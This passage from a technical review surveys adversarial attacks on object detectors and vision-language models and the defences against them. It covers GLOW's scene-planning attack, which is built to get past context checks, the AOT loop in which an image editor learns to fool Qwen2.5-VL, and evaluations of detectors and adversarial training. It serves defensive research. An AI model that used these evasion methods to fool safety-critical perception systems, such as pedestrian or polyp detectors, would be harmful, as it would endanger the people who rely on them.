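| Crowd with one pedestrian hidden | Yes | 0.40 |

The check flags every scene that scores below the threshold:

| Threshold | Missed attacks (of 4) | False alarms (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.42 | 0 | 3 |

No threshold works well, because the two attacks that suit their surroundings score higher than most of the normal scenes. The AUC for these eight scenes is 0.56, about the same as SCENE-BERT's result for hidden objects in COCO.

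In practice, normal images vastly outnumber attacked ones, so even a tiny false-alarm rate matters. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) describes a detector for pixel attacks on CLIP that raised 27 false alarms in 100,000 normal images, compared with 89 for the strongest earlier method. The detector doesn't check scene context, but these rates give a useful sense of scale. A camera system checking ten images a second would raise about 10 false alarms an hour at the lower rate and 32 at the higher one.

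### Attacks that plan a plausible scene

*GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks designed to get past context checks. An ordinary attack might cause one boat in a harbour to be labelled a "car" while the boats around it keep their correct labels. GLOW instead plans a false label for every object in the photograph.

It searches a collection of labelled photographs for one that contains the wanted label in about the same place, with other objects in similar positions. Its score for each candidate is

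s = s₁ − λ · s₂

where s₁ measures how well the target object's box overlaps a box with the wanted label, s₂ measures how badly the remaining boxes match, and λ sets the balance. GLOW copies the labels from the best match, and an existing pixel attack then pushes the detector towards the full list. If the attacker asks only for a "traffic light" somewhere in the picture, GLOW changes the object whose box has the most typical size and position for a traffic light.

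The table gives success rates on COCO for wanted labels unlike anything in the photograph. To succeed, an attack had to give the target object the wanted label and pass the checks in the column heading. The first two columns are for white-box attacks, and the last is for a detector the attack had not used.

| Attack | Co-occurrence check | Co-occurrence and layout checks | Both checks, new detector |
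|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the target object | 64% | 11% | 1% |
| Give every object the same label | 89% | 18% | 1% |
| Earlier context-aware attack | 86% | 9% | 1% |
| GLOW | 85% | 20% | 2% |

A simple co-occurrence check is evidently very weak, because an attacker can pass it by giving every object the same label. The layout check stopped most attacks, including GLOW's. Bao, Liu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of about 30% over earlier methods, but against this check GLOW succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 18% for the crudest method. GLOW's lead was clearer when it could choose which object to change, with the target label appearing in a plausible layout 32% of the time, compared with 21% for the best alternative. On a new detector, GLOW's rate was only 3%.

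The researchers devised the layout check themselves, and they did not test GLOW against SCENE-BERT. However, in pairwise comparisons, people preferred GLOW's results to those of every competing method, which is some evidence that its layouts are more plausible.

Someone who places a physical object in a street can't relabel everything around it the way GLOW does. But they may not need to, because they can choose an object that suits the place, such as the fallen leaves used in the depth attack. The real surroundings are then consistent with the model's wrong output.

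### Vision-language models as context checks

SCENE-BERT can't detect that a cone is far too large, because it discards the size of every box. A vision-language model can process the image itself. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, tested this on 97,722 COCO photographs in which Stable Diffusion had replaced one object with another from a random category. They used three large vision-language models to assess whether each new object had a plausible location and size and could appear with the other objects.

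The researchers kept the models' verdicts only for the 73,929 images on which all three agreed. In a sample of 1,000 of these, the verdicts matched human judgement 95.1% of the time. That rate is high, but the sample excludes the quarter of images on which the models disagreed, and an adversarial object fitted to its scene would probably be among those difficult cases.

The large models were too slow for many practical uses, so Yang and colleagues trained three small ones, each for a single criterion. Their accuracy on new inpainted images was 66% for size, 75% for location and 80% for co-occurrence. On 2,000 unaltered photographs, where every object counted as belonging, they wrongly rejected 17%, 9% and 13% of objects respectively. Rejecting every object that failed at least one test would give a false-alarm rate far too high for a car, between 17% and 38% depending on how often the models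 wrongly rejected the same objects.

The dataset was meant for finding edited photographs, and none of its objects was optimised to fool a detector. But Yang and colleagues found that Flux and Qwen Image, two newer and stronger inpainting models, were less likely than Stable Diffusion to draw objects that don't fit the scene. An attacker who uses a newer generator may therefore get a plausible object without specifically aiming for one.

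Vision-language models also rely on context to decide what is in a picture, which could make them poor at noticing the objects they are supposed to flag. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked models 2,000 yes/no questions about unexpected objects that were present and expected objects that were missing. In one example, GPT-5 found the computer mouse in an office but not a prominent train. Overall, it recognised 71% of the unexpected objects and correctly rejected 89% of the missing ones. The detector Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro had the opposite bias, finding 92% of the unexpected objects but correctly rejecting only 55% of the missing ones. Using a detector to find objects and a language model to judge them might therefore work better than either alone.

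Training on just 600 questions of this kind raised the F1 score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 79.6 to 82.8. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, averaged here over "yes" and "no" answers. Most of the gain came from rejecting missing objects, where accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Recognition of unexpected objects rose only from 74.6% to 75.9%, so the training did little for the ability a context check needs most. The trained model also improved on another benchmark, AMBER, and stayed about the same on a third, but Li, Ling and colleagues drew all their own questions from COCO.

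Another approach looks for unusual patterns in a model's responses instead of odd objects. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, compare an image with many general text prompts and train a small classifier on the resulting pattern. They report that the classifier remained fairly effective against attacks it had not trained on. Those attacks altered an image's pixels, though, and a real object in view of the camera might produce a normal pattern.

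### How far does adversarial training carry over?

Adversarial training can make a model robust to one kind of attack but not another. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tests a Faster R-CNN detector trained on faint, image-wide perturbations. The detector's average precision was 96% on clean images and at least 93% under two faint attacks. It fell to 55% with an ordinary adversarial patch, 29% and 40% with two adversarial clothing textures, and 10% with a patch designed for T-shirts.

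Training on patches has a similar problem. According to *TRACE*, which introduces an alternative, conventional adversarial training often overfits to the patches it uses. This matters for generated content because an attacker can keep making new versions. The road-surface posters, for example, still sometimes worked after the detector had trained on similar ones.

A defender can use a generator too, and produce a varied supply of the images that the model gets wrong.

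### Generated false alarms in medical images

The clearest gains on ordinary images come from medicine. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Targeted False Positive Synthesis via Detector-guided Adversarial Diffusion Attacker* that polyp-detection software produces about five false alarms a minute during a colonoscopy. They generated pictures of healthy tissue that a detector mistook for polyps, then trained the detector on them as examples of "no polyp".

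This works only if the generated tissue really is healthy. The researchers therefore trained their diffusion model on backgrounds alone, with the loss

L = E ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (ε − ε_θ)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the model's prediction of it, and m is 1 inside the box around a polyp and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by 1 − m removes polyps from the loss, so the loss does not train the model to draw them.

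The method makes a training image by inpainting a chosen region of a real photograph. At every denoising step, it uses the detector's gradients to shift the picture slightly towards something the detector would report as a polyp. The resulting images include folds, round openings and shiny highlights. The table compares how detectors trained with and without these images perform on real photographs.

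| Detector and dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO, Kvasir | 0.941 → 0.983 | 0.940 → 0.956 | 0.941 → 0.969 |
| YOLO, hospital data | 0.894 → 0.942 | 0.813 → 0.845 | 0.852 → 0.891 |
| DETR, Kvasir | 0.950 → 0.980 | 0.856 → 0.880 | 0.901 → 0.927 |
| DETR, hospital data | 0.873 → 0.918 | 0.574 → 0.592 | 0.693 → 0.720 |

Precision rose most, as intended, and recall did not fall. Both parts of the method were necessary. With an ordinary diffusion model in place of the background-only one, YOLO's F1 on Kvasir was 0.931, below the 0.941 it reached without generated images. Zhou and colleagues explain that the ordinary model sometimes drew real polyps, which were labelled as healthy tissue in training. With the background-only model but no guidance from the detector, F1 was 0.947.

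Making the images as deceptive as possible also made retraining less effective. At the best setting, 88.5% of the generated Kvasir images fooled the detector. A stronger attack raised that to 95.1%, but the retrained detector's F1 fell from 0.969 to 0.954. On the hospital data, the stronger attack removed most of the benefit of retraining.

These results show that training on generated mistakes can improve accuracy on clean images, but the test was small. The researchers tested on a tenth of Kvasir's 1,000 images, so the rise in precision corresponds to roughly four fewer false alarms. Every source image contains a polyp, whereas most frames in a real colonoscopy don't. The test images were also a random sample of the same collections used for training, so they don't show whether the improvement would extend to another hospital's equipment. The researchers didn't attack the retrained detectors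 again, with their own generator or anyone else's.

### An attacker and a defender that train each other

*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to questions about images. Its method, Adversarial Opponent Training (AOT), alternates between an attacker and a defender. The attacker is an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit. The defender is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that answers questions such as where a phone is relative to a bottle.

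The untrained editor was a poor attacker. When the question was about a bicycle's position, it added another bicycle, which made the question ambiguous. The researchers therefore built a starter set of good distractors. They extended photographs beyond their original edges to create busier scenes, and a larger vision-language model removed scenes that looked unrealistic, seemed to combine separate scenes or contained extra copies of the objects in the question. An inpainting model then added a distractor that did not overlap those objects or share their names. The researchers kept an image only if the defender answered correctly before the addition and wrongly after it.

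Three rounds of reinforcement learning followed, each with these steps:

- The attacker edits images and earns a reward of 1 if the defender answers wrongly twice, or 0.2 if the edit is valid but doesn't fool it. The reward is 0 if any object in the question has changed too much, which means a structural similarity (SSIM) below 0.3.
- The defender answers a question about each new image ten times. The researchers keep the image only if three to seven of the answers are correct, so that it is neither too easy nor too hard.
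- The defender trains on the images that remain and earns most of its reward for correct answers.

The limit of 0.3 is loose, and SSIM measures structure better than colour. The attacker also learned to change existing objects, and in one case turned a blue suitcase red. An edit like that could pass the test even if it changed the right answer to a question about the suitcase.

The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of detailed, ordinary images. The middle column of results is a control, in which the model trained on the clean images without any attack.

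| Model | Benchmark | Before | Clean training | AOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VStar | 71.0% | 74.8% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | HRBench-4K | 64.1% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VStar | 79.0% | 81.9% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HRBench-4K | 70.3% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | VStar | 51.3% | 53.8% | 55.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | HRBench-4K | 57.9% | 60.1% | 63.3% |

Most of the headline 8.3-point gain on HRBench-4K came from extra training, since training on clean images alone provided 7.6 of those points. The attacks made a larger difference on VStar, but VStar is also the benchmark closest to the training data, because the starting photographs came from a related VStar dataset.

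The results for Qwen3-VL and Gemma are more convincing evidence that the benefit carries over, because those models trained on images made to fool Qwen2.5-VL and still did better than with clean training. As in the polyp study, the hardest examples were not the best ones. After two rounds, training on them alone gave 73.1% on VStar, compared with 77.3% for the mixture of moderate difficulty.

Training did not seem to hurt performance on ordinary tasks, since Qwen2.5-VL improved on all five general benchmarks, by 0.4 to 4.7 points. But all the adversarial images came from one family of image editor, and benchmarks of ordinary images don't test whether the model would resist distractors made by a different family.

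### When training teaches the wrong cue

Adversarial training can also create a new weakness. A detector trained on many pictures of people in adversarial clothing, always labeled "person", may learn that the pattern means a person is present. It may then report a person wherever the pattern appears, even on an empty wall. An attacker could use this to cause false pedestrian detections.

In *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that after a standard form of adversarial training called AT-Mix, the false-positive rate on adversarial textures with no person behind them was 46.9%. Their method, InsCAT, reduced it to 7.3%.

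InsCAT trains the detector with matched examples. It brings the internal features of a person in an adversarial texture closer to those of the same person without the texture, and pushes them away from the features of the texture alone. The detector then has to find the person by what the two pictures share. Like the polyp method, InsCAT depends on examples that look like the target to the detector but do not contain it.

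The better detector's advantage did not come simply from reporting fewer people. On street scenes with rendered adversarial textures, its average precision was 82.3%, 11.1 points above the strongest alternative. In tests with printed garments, its F1 score was 96.6% and its false-positive rate was 1.8%.

Huang, Ren and colleagues used eight independently generated textures and three families of detector, which is fairly good evidence that the benefit extends beyond one pattern or one model. However, the targets were always people, and a texture on clothing is a narrower threat than an object an attacker can generate in any shape. The texture-only rate and the score under attack also don't measure how well the detector finds people in ordinary clothes, so they can't show whether the training made it worse at that.
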